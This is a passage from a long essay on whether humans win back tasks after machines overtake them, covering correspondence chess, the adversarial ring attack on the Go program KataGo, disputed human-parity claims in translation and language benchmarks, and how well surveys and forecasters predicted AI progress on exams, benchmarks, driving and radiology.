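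In one game, an opening book recommended a line that left White a pawn ahead. The programs of the time rated it highly, but Edwards saw that Black could block the position and draw. He found another move that led to an ending he could win. The win was too far ahead for the programs to find, though "not outside the horizon of a hard-working human". In a 2017 game against the Russian correspondence champion, he prepared a new twelfth move that appeared at first to lose a piece. Programs also misjudged it until they had searched deeply enough. He had the idea himself and used a program to confirm it.

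Edwards says stronger programs that use neural networks have almost put an end to this. In the 32nd final he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make Sergey Osipov push one pawn by one square. Edwards believed he could win if he forced the pawn to advance again, but this would have taken more than 50 moves, and a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. He tried another plan and the game was drawn. He thinks slow manoeuvres like this may be the main hope people have left.

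Edwards won the title partly because an opponent made a clerical error. *Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023), a blog post by another correspondence player, reviews the rest of the final. Of the final's 136 games, 119 were draws. Most of the others were losses by a player who had withdrawn, and in one a player resigned a level position. Excluding that game and the withdrawn player's games, only three of the remaining 119 games had a winner, and two of those three were lost through a blunder in a single move.

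The next final had 126 draws and ten wins, all ten against Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion who had died during the tournament (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The ten players who got those points shared the title.

The championship has saturated, as benchmarks do, so its results no longer show whether people add anything to the programs' play. If good play by both sides leads to a draw, and programs can defend any sound position, then a player who adds a little will draw just as often as one who adds nothing.

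Games between people of very different ability are a better test. *Stockfish vs. Stockfish* was written by a player who holds a correspondence title and is rated about 2200 in ordinary chess. He says that if he used a program against someone rated 1200 who just played the same program's moves, he would have virtually no chance of winning. In the 2021–22 season he drew both games with a player rated 1650. Without programs, his rating would give him an expected score of about 96% in each game, though two games are very little evidence.

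### The trick that beat KataGo

Machines had dominated Go for about five years when Wang and colleagues found a way to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs, nearly every time. They trained a second program, which they call an adversary, specifically to beat KataGo rather than to be a better Go player overall.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, while the adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its losses. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started untrained, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. They moved on to later versions as it began to win, and then let KataGo search more positions before each move.

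The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, by tricking it into ending the game while it was behind on points. This worked only because of the scoring rules used in computer Go, and the researchers blocked it by stopping KataGo from passing too early. They then trained another adversary with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it found a much more serious weakness.

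A player in Go captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, slowly surrounded it, and captured the whole group at once. For most of the game KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often fell only one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the group.

The researchers measured KataGo's search in visits, which are roughly the positions it examines for each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo lost 97% of its games to the adversary. With ten million, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72%, though over only 50 games. Faster hardware therefore reduces the weakness but does not remove it.

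People could use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games until he could carry out its plan himself. He then won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with that advantage would beat any opponent almost every time. Other people have since repeated the attack against several of the best Go programs. However, nobody is known to have discovered the plan without a program's help.

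### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which such a ring was forming. The adversary that had found the trick eventually won none of 50 games against a version trained this way, even though that version used only 32 visits. But after more training against the repaired versions, the adversary began to win again with a slightly different ring.

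Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest. Each row of this table is about a different version of KataGo or a different amount of search, and the researchers retrained the adversary between versions:

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before the repair | 10,000,000 | 72% |
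| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to find a new way to win. By the end KataGo could beat all of the earlier adversaries, but the last one still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. So the defence made KataGo harder to beat with an adversary trained on little computing power, as long as KataGo searched enough.

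Tseng and colleagues also built a strong new Go program with a different kind of neural network, because KataGo's developer had suggested that KataGo's network might evaluate groups by a local rule that fails on large rings. The new program lost 78% of its games to an adversary that used the same trick. The team now suspects that the weakness comes from training a program only against itself, since it may never face an opponent who builds such positions.

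An experienced player can explain the danger to a novice, who will then avoid it in all its forms, but each repaired version of KataGo had trouble with rings slightly different from those it had trained on. A human expert could also carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

### Did humans retake the lead at Go?

There is a good case that humans won back Go in 2023. Machines had dominated the game, but a person using an attack beat a leading program in most of their games, under the same rules and ordinary playing conditions. The attack also worked against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and several other programs, so machines no longer dominated people who knew it.

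One reply is that Pelrine got the idea from a machine. This matters if we want to know whether people can still discover things about Go that machines miss. It matters less for deciding who wins, because chess professionals also prepare with programs and we still count their victories as human.

More importantly, the trick takes little skill at Go. The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. The three form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so no set of ratings can describe them. Under the Elo formula, the adversary's 97% win rate against KataGo would put it about 600 points above KataGo, and therefore above every professional in the world, even though a club player can beat it.

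G(t) is defined as the difference between two strengths, but here strength depends on the opponent. KataGo is far ahead if we judge players by their results against a varied field or by their play in ordinary positions, but in 2023 it was behind if we judge by a match against a person who had studied its faults. Pelrine did not become a better Go player than KataGo in the sense that matters to professionals who ask it to analyse their games. I would therefore call this a local weakness and not a reversal, but only if "better at Go" means playing better in general.

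Pelrine could study KataGo for as long as he liked, while the bot could not change its play between games. A professional who had lost one huge ring in this way would watch out for the next. But we can't defend the original claim by calling the games unfair, because Kasparov made a similar complaint about Deep Blue. If unequal preparation invalidates Pelrine's wins, it also casts doubt on the most famous machine victory in chess.

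The lead also went back and forth between KataGo and the adversaries, which Branwen thought such curves don't do. The adversary won nearly every game in 2022, lost nearly every game to repaired versions of KataGo in 2023, and then, after further training, again won more than half. Neither side had to become much better at Go in general. A lead that depends on one weakness can change hands whenever somebody repairs that weakness or finds a new one.

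### Results that only look like reversals

People sometimes seem to win back a task that machines had never really taken. In 2018 Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system translated news as well as people did. Bilingual raters had compared its translations with human ones, one sentence at a time, and found no significant difference.

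Later that year, *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, by Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, reported that professional translators preferred the human versions more strongly when judging whole articles than when judging single sentences. Mistakes such as translating the same name in two ways become visible in a whole article. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), by Toral, Castilho and colleagues, also found that about half of the Chinese test sentences had themselves been translated from English. Such text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. On text first written in Chinese, human translators were ahead.

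Human scores on tests of language understanding have been a flawed basis for comparing people with programs. On GLUE, a collection of nine such tests, programs passed the human average of 87.1 in 2019. That average came from paid volunteers on the internet who had read short instructions and practised on about 20 examples per test, whereas the programs had trained on thousands. A harder successor, SuperGLUE, soon followed, and programs passed its human score in early 2021. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) points out that people and programs had often answered different numbers of questions, and that some of the official answers were wrong.

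Because of these corrections, nobody can tell from the original announcements when machines overtook humans. The corrections put humans back in the lead by changing the recorded results, not what humans or machines could do. They also don't show that machines stayed behind for long, as language models have improved enormously since.

Other apparent reversals happen because the task has changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored far lower on ARC-AGI-3 than its older model o3 had on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, but humans had not regained anything, because the newer benchmark is a different test. Tasks can also change without anyone intending it. A program that recognises this year's spam will miss some of next year's, because spammers keep changing it. If no one retrains the program, a person who reads the news may overtake it without having improved.

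Finally, people can win after a machine has won once but before it dominates. The Alberta poker program PsOpti gave Gautam Rao trouble at first, but he learned how it played and beat it. In Arimaa, programs won three games in 2010 and only one in 2011. Neither case counts against the claim, because humans were still the better players throughout. But if we decide that machines dominate only once humans have stopped winning, no human win can ever refute the claim. To avoid this, we have to set the standard for dominance before looking at what happened next.

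### The matches nobody plays

Reversals might also be rare because people stop looking for them. IBM refused Kasparov a third match with Deep Blue. DeepMind withdrew AlphaGo from competition after it beat Ke Jie in 2017. No world champion has played a major match on equal terms against a chess program since 2006. A company that has just won has little to gain from a rematch, and sponsors won't pay for one when everybody expects the same result.

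Even the players who work with programs are losing interest. The ICCF wanted 17 players for its 34th correspondence final but started with 15 because too few qualified players agreed to play. In August 2025 Tani proposed postponing the 35th final to 2027 for the same reason.

The lack of rematches probably doesn't matter much for chess. Since 2006, millions of people have been able to download a program stronger than Deep Blue and play it at home, and a grandmaster who found a reliable way to beat it would become famous.

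The same argument would have seemed just as convincing for Go in 2021. KataGo had been available since 2019, and many professionals used it to practise and to analyse their games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weaknesses before they did. Professionals consult a program to learn good moves, so they have no reason to build the strange positions in which it goes wrong. A program found these weaknesses by trying millions of moves solely to beat KataGo. Nobody can say how many other machine champions have a similar weakness until somebody searches each of them as thoroughly.

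### When the lead is safe

The claim that humans don't win back tasks from machines holds best where the rules and scoring stay fixed, people keep the best programs running, and humans and machines have played enough games to show that the machines are far ahead. Under these conditions, the gap in general playing strength has only grown, and human players have improved far too slowly to close it. In chess, there is no sign that humans will ever regain the lead.

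A machine's lead over humans is less safe when an opponent can study a fixed program for as long as they like and choose the situations it has to handle. The program's average performance then matters little, because the opponent will look for the cases where it does worst. This applies more to spam filters and fraud detectors, which people try to fool, than to programs that label holiday photographs.

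The claim is also harder to test in open-ended work, because the work changes. If a tax program makes mistakes after the law changes, accountants may do better than the program until its makers update it. Whether the accountants have won back their old task or been given a new one depends partly on how we define the task.

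## How accurate have forecasts for exams, benchmarks and jobs been?

Most of the old forecasts we have about chess and Go survive because somebody happened to remember them. Forecasts about exams, benchmarks and jobs are better recorded. Since 2016, researchers have asked hundreds of people for dates or probabilities on long lists of tasks and have kept all the answers, including those that later looked badly wrong.

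### The 2016 survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two of the main machine learning conferences in 2015 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634, and 352 (21%) answered in May and June 2016. The questions covered when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, as well as a few occupations and 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and winning the World Series of Poker. Each milestone went to a random group of at least 24 respondents.

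A milestone counted as reached once it was feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Some respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this. Others gave the probability for fixed numbers of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. These are some of the dates at which the average reached 50%:

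| Task | Date |
|---|---|
| Translating languages | 2024 |
| Writing a high-school essay | 2026 |
| Driving a truck | 2027 |
| Working in retail | 2031 |
| Writing a bestselling book | 2049 |
| Working as a surgeon | 2053 |

The forecast dates depend on how the question is asked and how the answers are combined. When asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of composing a top-forty song, survey respondents gave a median answer of ten years away. When asked for the chance of this happening within ten years, they gave a median answer of 27.5%. The forecast for AI writing a bestselling book is 2049 if we average the respondents' probability curves, but 2046 if we take the median answer to the 50% question. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same survey with a third method and got 2059.

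### Scoring the survey

In February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, Patrick Levermore of the research group Rethink Priorities checked which of the 32 milestones had been reached. Because "feasible" allowed a laboratory a year to do the work, Levermore (2023) scored the experts' forecasts for the first five and a half years. He estimated that they had expected about nine milestones by then, and he judged that ten had been reached. Their Brier score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for constant 50% forecasts.

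He rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that the survey had asked about. If the experts saw a 10% chance by year three and a 50% chance by year ten, he counted this as 10%. (He rounded anything lower up to 10%.) This sorts the milestones into three groups:

| Experts' probability, rounded | Milestones | Happened by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

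The Brier score follows from the table:

B = (18 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 0.21

Another edition of the same analysis, Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), gives an average score of 0.19. Levermore had first judged that AI could beat the best players of the computer game StarCraft but couldn't explain its own moves in a game. He reversed both judgements after a reader questioned them. The StarCraft change didn't affect the average, because the experts had given that milestone 50%, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met. They had given the milestone on explaining moves 10%, so its score rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to an average over 32 milestones. The whole difference between the two editions comes from this one debatable judgement about whether a program can explain how it plays.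 Levermore thought the true number of milestones met could be from 7 to 15.

He also calculated how the experts would have scored if their dates had been later or earlier. He reports a score of about 0.27 if every date had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if every date had been closer by the same factor. He concluded that the experts had judged the general pace of progress fairly well. But applying the rounding rule he describes to the table he published gives scores of 0.24 and 0.25, so the experts' advantage may be smaller than he thought.

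A forecaster can judge the general pace of progress well without knowing which tasks machines will do first. One who expected nine of the 32 milestones to be met, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the experts. Levermore tested whether the experts knew the order by shuffling their dates among the milestones at random, which gave a score of 0.31. However, he shuffled only once, and the result was worse than average. With his rounding rule, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and roughly one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the experts' real answers. The experts probably knew something about the order, but this test is weak evidence for it.

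Forecasts scored in 2023 also weren't penalised for dating a milestone much too late if it hadn't happened yet. The experts' median date for AI proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 2066. For matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest for American and Canadian students, it was 2051. Neither had happened by 2023, so both forecasts counted as nearly perfect. AI systems have since solved longstanding open problems, and the 2066 date now looks about forty years too late.

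Forecasts are hard to score precisely. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes a prediction its author made in January 2026 that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a burst of news about theorems proved by AI, she decided that her prediction had failed, but then looked into it and found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

### The same questions six years later

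The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, scored the 2016 survey too and was at first more impressed than Levermore. He compared the experts' 50% dates with what had happened and found six that were too early and six that were too late. He was especially struck by the high-school history essay. The median answer to the 50% question had been 2023, and in his judgement AI began to write good essays that year. (Levermore had counted this milestone as not yet met in February.)

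He then looked at the survey that Grace's group ran in the summer of 2022, which put the same questions to mostly different respondents. Nine milestones had been reached by the time he wrote, and the 2022 experts had predicted that all nine would come later than they did. They had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

Machines had reached some of these milestones before the survey went out. The program Pluribus beat leading poker professionals in 2019, yet in 2022 the median expert expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. The respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask them about something already done, but that can't explain their forecasts for the five other milestones that Alexander's judges ruled ChatGPT had met. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the survey closed, and the experts had expected those milestones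 to take five, four, five, ten and nine years.

Alexander also found that the order in which AI achieved the tasks had almost no relation to the order the experts had expected, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2. The experts in both surveys had expected the video game Angry Birds to be among the first. In 2016 they gave a 90% chance that AI would beat the best human players within six years, but by 2023 it still hadn't. That may be because few people tried, since a company gains little from building an AI that excels at Angry Birds.

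Alexander suspects that one group of experts did so well and the next so badly because many people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of estimating a date. Suppose that everyone says "about six years" for a task that seems hard but not hopeless. People asked in 2016 will say 2022, and people asked in 2022 will say 2028. If a machine succeeds in 2023, the first group will be off by one year and the second by five, though both used the same rule.

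We can test this by checking how far the dates moved between the surveys. If respondents always placed a milestone the same number of years away, each date would have moved six years later. If they were estimating real dates and had learned nothing new, the dates would have stayed the same. The median milestone moved three years later. AI had made a lot of progress between 2016 and 2022, so informed respondents should if anything have moved their dates earlier. The result therefore supports Alexander's suspicion.

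Respondents didn't put every task the same number of years away, though. Between the two surveys, the expected date moved 29 years earlier for publishable theorems and 24 years earlier for the Putnam contest. Zhang and colleagues had already found a similar change in 2019, when researchers expected a machine to write a bestselling novel by 2034. The 2016 answers, analysed by the same method, had given 2059. Language models had improved a lot in those three years. Experts evidently do respond to news about a specific task, but a forecast that moves by 25 years in three years can't have had much evidence behind it.

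### Benchmarks that fell early

People who forecast for a living might do better than AI researchers, who are not trained forecasters. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started a contest for professional forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays them for accuracy. They had to predict the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems from Steinhardt's group. When the group released it, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what any program could do.

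Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022. On the last day of that month, Google announced a model that scored 50.3%. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly bold.

The forecasts were too low partly because progress barely shows when scores are very low, as in Arimaa. Converting the scores to Elo points, with the benchmark as the opponent, corrects for this. On that scale, the forecasters expected a gain of about 117 points and the real gain was about 454, almost four times as much, so this effect explains only part of the error.

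Bad luck also played a part, since the result would have missed the deadline if it had come a day later. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range the forecasters could give on some questions. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict the 2026 MATH score with no limit on the range. Google's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group gave only about a one in four chance of a higher score in 2026.

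Results on the other three benchmarks were more mixed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the forecasters expected a top score of 57.1%, and the best system got about 68%. Systems improved slightly faster than expected at recognising actions in videos, but slightly slower at classifying photographs altered to fool them.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a larger tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in various fields and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four questions about AI:

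| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school pupils. Shortly before the 2025 event, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that no AI system had yet reached a gold-medal score. AI systems did so that July. On the single question of whether AI would reach gold, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

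The four misses are not independent, because the same improvement in language models raised all the scores. A forecaster who underestimated that improvement was bound to be wrong on all four questions. The same forecasters greatly overestimated progress by 2024 in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in removing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 settled questions, the typical participant did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

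Later forecasters, who had seen all this, made the same mistake with programming. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) introduced a benchmark of programming contest problems and reported that the best model solved none of the hard ones without outside tools. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts then predicted that the best score on those hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's report, says that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later models might do worse on a harder set, but GPT-5.2's score had already met the forecast for 2030.

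### A benchmark that contained errors

Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, went from nearly unsolved to solved even faster. It consists of research-level math problems. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best system scored about 5%. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%, early in 2026, up from a previous best of 19%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had managed. Epoch declared the tier saturated fourteen months after its release.

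OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, but this doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 5 of those 28 problems and 10 of the 20 that Epoch had kept back.

In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath, described on its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of all the benchmark's problems. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, and Astra's score is for that set, so the rise from 5% to 97.6% compares scores on two different tests. The rise is still enormous, because correcting the errors can't turn a system that fails nearly every problem into one that solves nearly every problem. But suppose a forecaster had predicted in 2025 that the best system would score 60% on Tier 4 by a certain date, and the best system then solved every problem with a correct answer key. It might have scored about 60% on the original set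 and 100% on the corrected one. Whether the forecast was right would depend on which version was used, and the forecaster could not have specified that in 2025 because only the original existed.

### Forecasts that were about right or too fast

People don't always underestimate progress on benchmarks. Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022, shortly after the surprising MATH result. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that a year later he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and underestimated it on MMLU, and that both results were well within the range he had given.

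A larger test came in 2025, when 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of the year on five benchmarks. These are the median forecasts and the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
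| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Most of these forecasts were close, and only the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The participants were an unusual group. The organisers had recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI, and most expected very rapid progress for years to come. They also had some help from OpenAI's announcement of the model o3 while the survey was open, since o3 had already raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

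Faulty problems may also have kept the SWE-bench Verified score down. Epoch doubted this because it put the error rate at 5–10%. But OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a very good programmer who had never seen the answers might score no more than about 84%. If so, the forecasters overestimated the score that the benchmark allowed, and we can't tell whether they were also too optimistic about AI.

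The expert surveys were most clearly too optimistic about robots and games. In 2016 the median expert gave a 50% chance that a machine would fold laundry as well as the best humans by about the end of 2021, but Alexander still listed this as undone in 2023. Levermore found that AI had advanced faster at writing text and code than experts forecast in 2016, and more slowly at playing games and controlling robots.

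### Driving, missed in both directions

Forecasters have been wrong about driving in both directions. In *The New Division of Labor*, a 2004 book about which work computers would take over, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving in traffic as an example of work that would stay with people. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering and writing down the rules for turning left across oncoming traffic, because the driver has to take account of so many things at once.

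Levy and Murnane had good evidence at the time. In March 2004 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best one covered about seven miles of a course more than 140 miles long. But in October 2005 five vehicles finished a similar course, and in 2010 Google revealed that its cars had been driving themselves on public roads in California, with a person at the wheel in case of trouble. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down all the rules for driving. Instead, engineers trained neural networks to recognise cars and pedestrians from examples, and gave the vehicles laser sensors and detailed maps.

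After these successes, companies started to make errors in the opposite direction:

| Who and when | What they promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Self-driving cars for ordinary people within five years | In October 2020 Google's sister company Waymo opened rides without a driver to the public in part of Phoenix |
| Ford, 2016 | A taxi service using cars without steering wheels by 2021 | Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
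| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

Some of this was advertising. A company that is raising money or selling cars has reasons to name an early date. But there is also a difficulty that a good demonstration conceals, which is that people rarely have serious accidents. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation took the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no more dangerous. If a car's true death rate per mile is r, the chance of no deaths in n miles is about e^(−rn). For 95% confidence this has to fall to 0.05, so

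n = −ln(0.05) / r = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover about 275 million miles. A passenger may think a car is finished after it goes a thousand miles without a mistake, but engineers still can't tell whether it is ten times safer than a human driver or ten times more dangerous. Companies can learn much sooner from minor accidents and simulations. People watching the early demonstrations couldn't see any of this.

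By 2026 robotaxis were common in some places. Waymo announced in February that it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its cars stay within areas the company has chosen and mapped, while a licensed driver can drive in an unfamiliar town, perhaps in snow.

How wrong the 2004 forecast was depends on the standard used. If the standard is carrying passengers around part of one city without a driver, machines met it in 2020, sixteen years after the book came out. If it is driving wherever a person can, they have not met it yet. Brin's promise was about three years too early by the first standard and at least nine years too early by the second.

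### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that neural networks would do better than these doctors, who interpret X-rays and other scans, within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The ten years are almost over, and hospitals want more radiologists than before. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed over 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), in the magazine Works in Progress, reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year. Hinton told the Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

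Hinton's remark combined a forecast about reading scans with advice to stop training radiologists. Programs did become good at finding particular diseases in particular kinds of scan, and many hospitals use them. But a radiologist also decides which scan a patient needs, discusses the results with other doctors and carries out some procedures. Someone has to take responsibility for the diagnosis. And if software makes each scan quicker to read, doctors may order more scans. So his advice could have been bad even if his forecast had been right.

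### Do tests fall early and jobs late?

Machines did well on MATH, the olympiad and LiveCodeBench Pro sooner than forecasters expected, while self-driving cars came later than companies promised and radiologists kept their jobs. These examples suggest that people underestimate machines on tests and overestimate them at work, but they don't establish a general rule.

The best evidence for such a pattern comes from questions chosen before anyone knew the answers. In 2019 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, a website that scores its users' forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had been settled by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias in either direction, but the forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and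 in the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures, though that could be chance.

This gives some support to half of the pattern, since benchmarks did move faster than forecasters expected, but much weaker support to the other half. Prieto points out that one computing question was about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and that the number of new papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Neither measures whether machines are taking over anyone's work. In the 2025 survey, the forecasters' largest real-world error was in the opposite direction. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined yearly revenue of $16 billion, but it came to $30.4 billion.

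The claim that machines take over jobs later than forecast rests mainly on driving and radiology, and people retell those stories because the forecasts failed. A correct forecast in 2016 that radiologists would keep their jobs would have attracted little attention. The famous benchmarks are a selected group too. Researchers design benchmarks around things that current systems can't do, so scores can only rise, and they talk about a benchmark most when a system beats it. Angry Birds also has fixed rules and a score, and it remained unbeaten for years after experts had expected machines to win, but few people use it as an example of slow progress.

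Forecasts about work and tests also come from different people. Companies that sell self-driving cars make many of the promises about driving, and they gain from optimism. Benchmark designers have a reason to stress how difficult their tests are. If we compare these two groups' forecasts, we will find too much optimism about work and too little about tests, even if machines' progress is equally hard to predict in both.

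The pattern probably still has a real cause, which is that we use different standards for tests and jobs. A benchmark counts as beaten when one system, from any company in the world and at almost any cost, gets a high score once. People say that machines have taken over a job only when they do it in most places, every day, at a price employers will pay and under rules regulators accept. A single high score comes earlier than such widespread use, so even a forecaster who judged the abilities of machines perfectly would be too early about jobs if they forgot this difference.

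Respondents to the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would drive trucks better and more cheaply than people by 2027. They were estimating when such machines could be built, not when haulage companies would buy them, so the forecast could come true on time while nearly every truck still has a driver.

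## Why does this matter for forecasts of general AI?

The researchers who estimated in 2016 when machines would drive trucks also estimated when machines would do everything. People call a machine that can do all or nearly all human work general AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), though their definitions differ widely. Forecasting when it will arrive means judging how hard many tasks are. Errors in those judgments don't simply average out, because the arrival date depends on how the tasks are connected.

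### The first task and the last

A forecast of when machines will be able to do every task on a list depends on the task that takes longest, while a forecast of when they will be able to do at least one depends on the task that comes first. These dates can be far apart even if all the tasks look equally hard.

Take ten tasks, and suppose that each has a 50% chance of falling by 2035, meaning that machines reach the crossing point by then. If the tasks are independent, so that success at one tells us nothing about the others, then

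P(all ten fall) = 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

P(at least one falls) = 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

Suppose machines have a 50% chance of mastering each of ten tasks. The chance that they master all ten is about 0.1% if the tasks are independent, but 50% if all ten depend on the same invention. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every individual task and still differ by a factor of about 500 on the chance that machines will do all of them.

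The dates at which machines beat humans at different tasks also spread out. Suppose there are ten independent tasks, and each one that machines haven't yet mastered has the same chance of being mastered every year. If that chance adds up to 50% over ten years, the median wait is one year for the first task and 39 years for the last. With a thousand such tasks, the median wait for the last is 105 years.

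Real tasks are probably somewhere in between. Suppose AI research has an even chance of going well, and machines have a 90% chance of beating humans at each task if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance for each task is still 50%, but the chance that machines beat humans at all ten is now 17%, and the chance that they do so at one or more is 83%. The число of tasks is also harder to predict. If the tasks were independent, machines would beat humans at between three and seven of them 89% of the time. In this example, there is about a three in four chance that they do so at either nine or more tasks or at most one.

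The chance that machines will beat humans at every task on a list can't be higher than the chance for the hardest one, however closely the tasks are connected. If machines are certain to beat humans at nine tasks by 2035 but have a 10% chance at the tenth, such as repairing a boiler in an old house, then the chance that they beat humans at all ten is 10%.

### Do tasks now fall together?

Board games were closer to being independent of one another. Sharp could play only Arimaa, and Deep Blue could play only chess. But the games were still somewhat connected, since the Monte Carlo method helped programs at both Go and Havannah.

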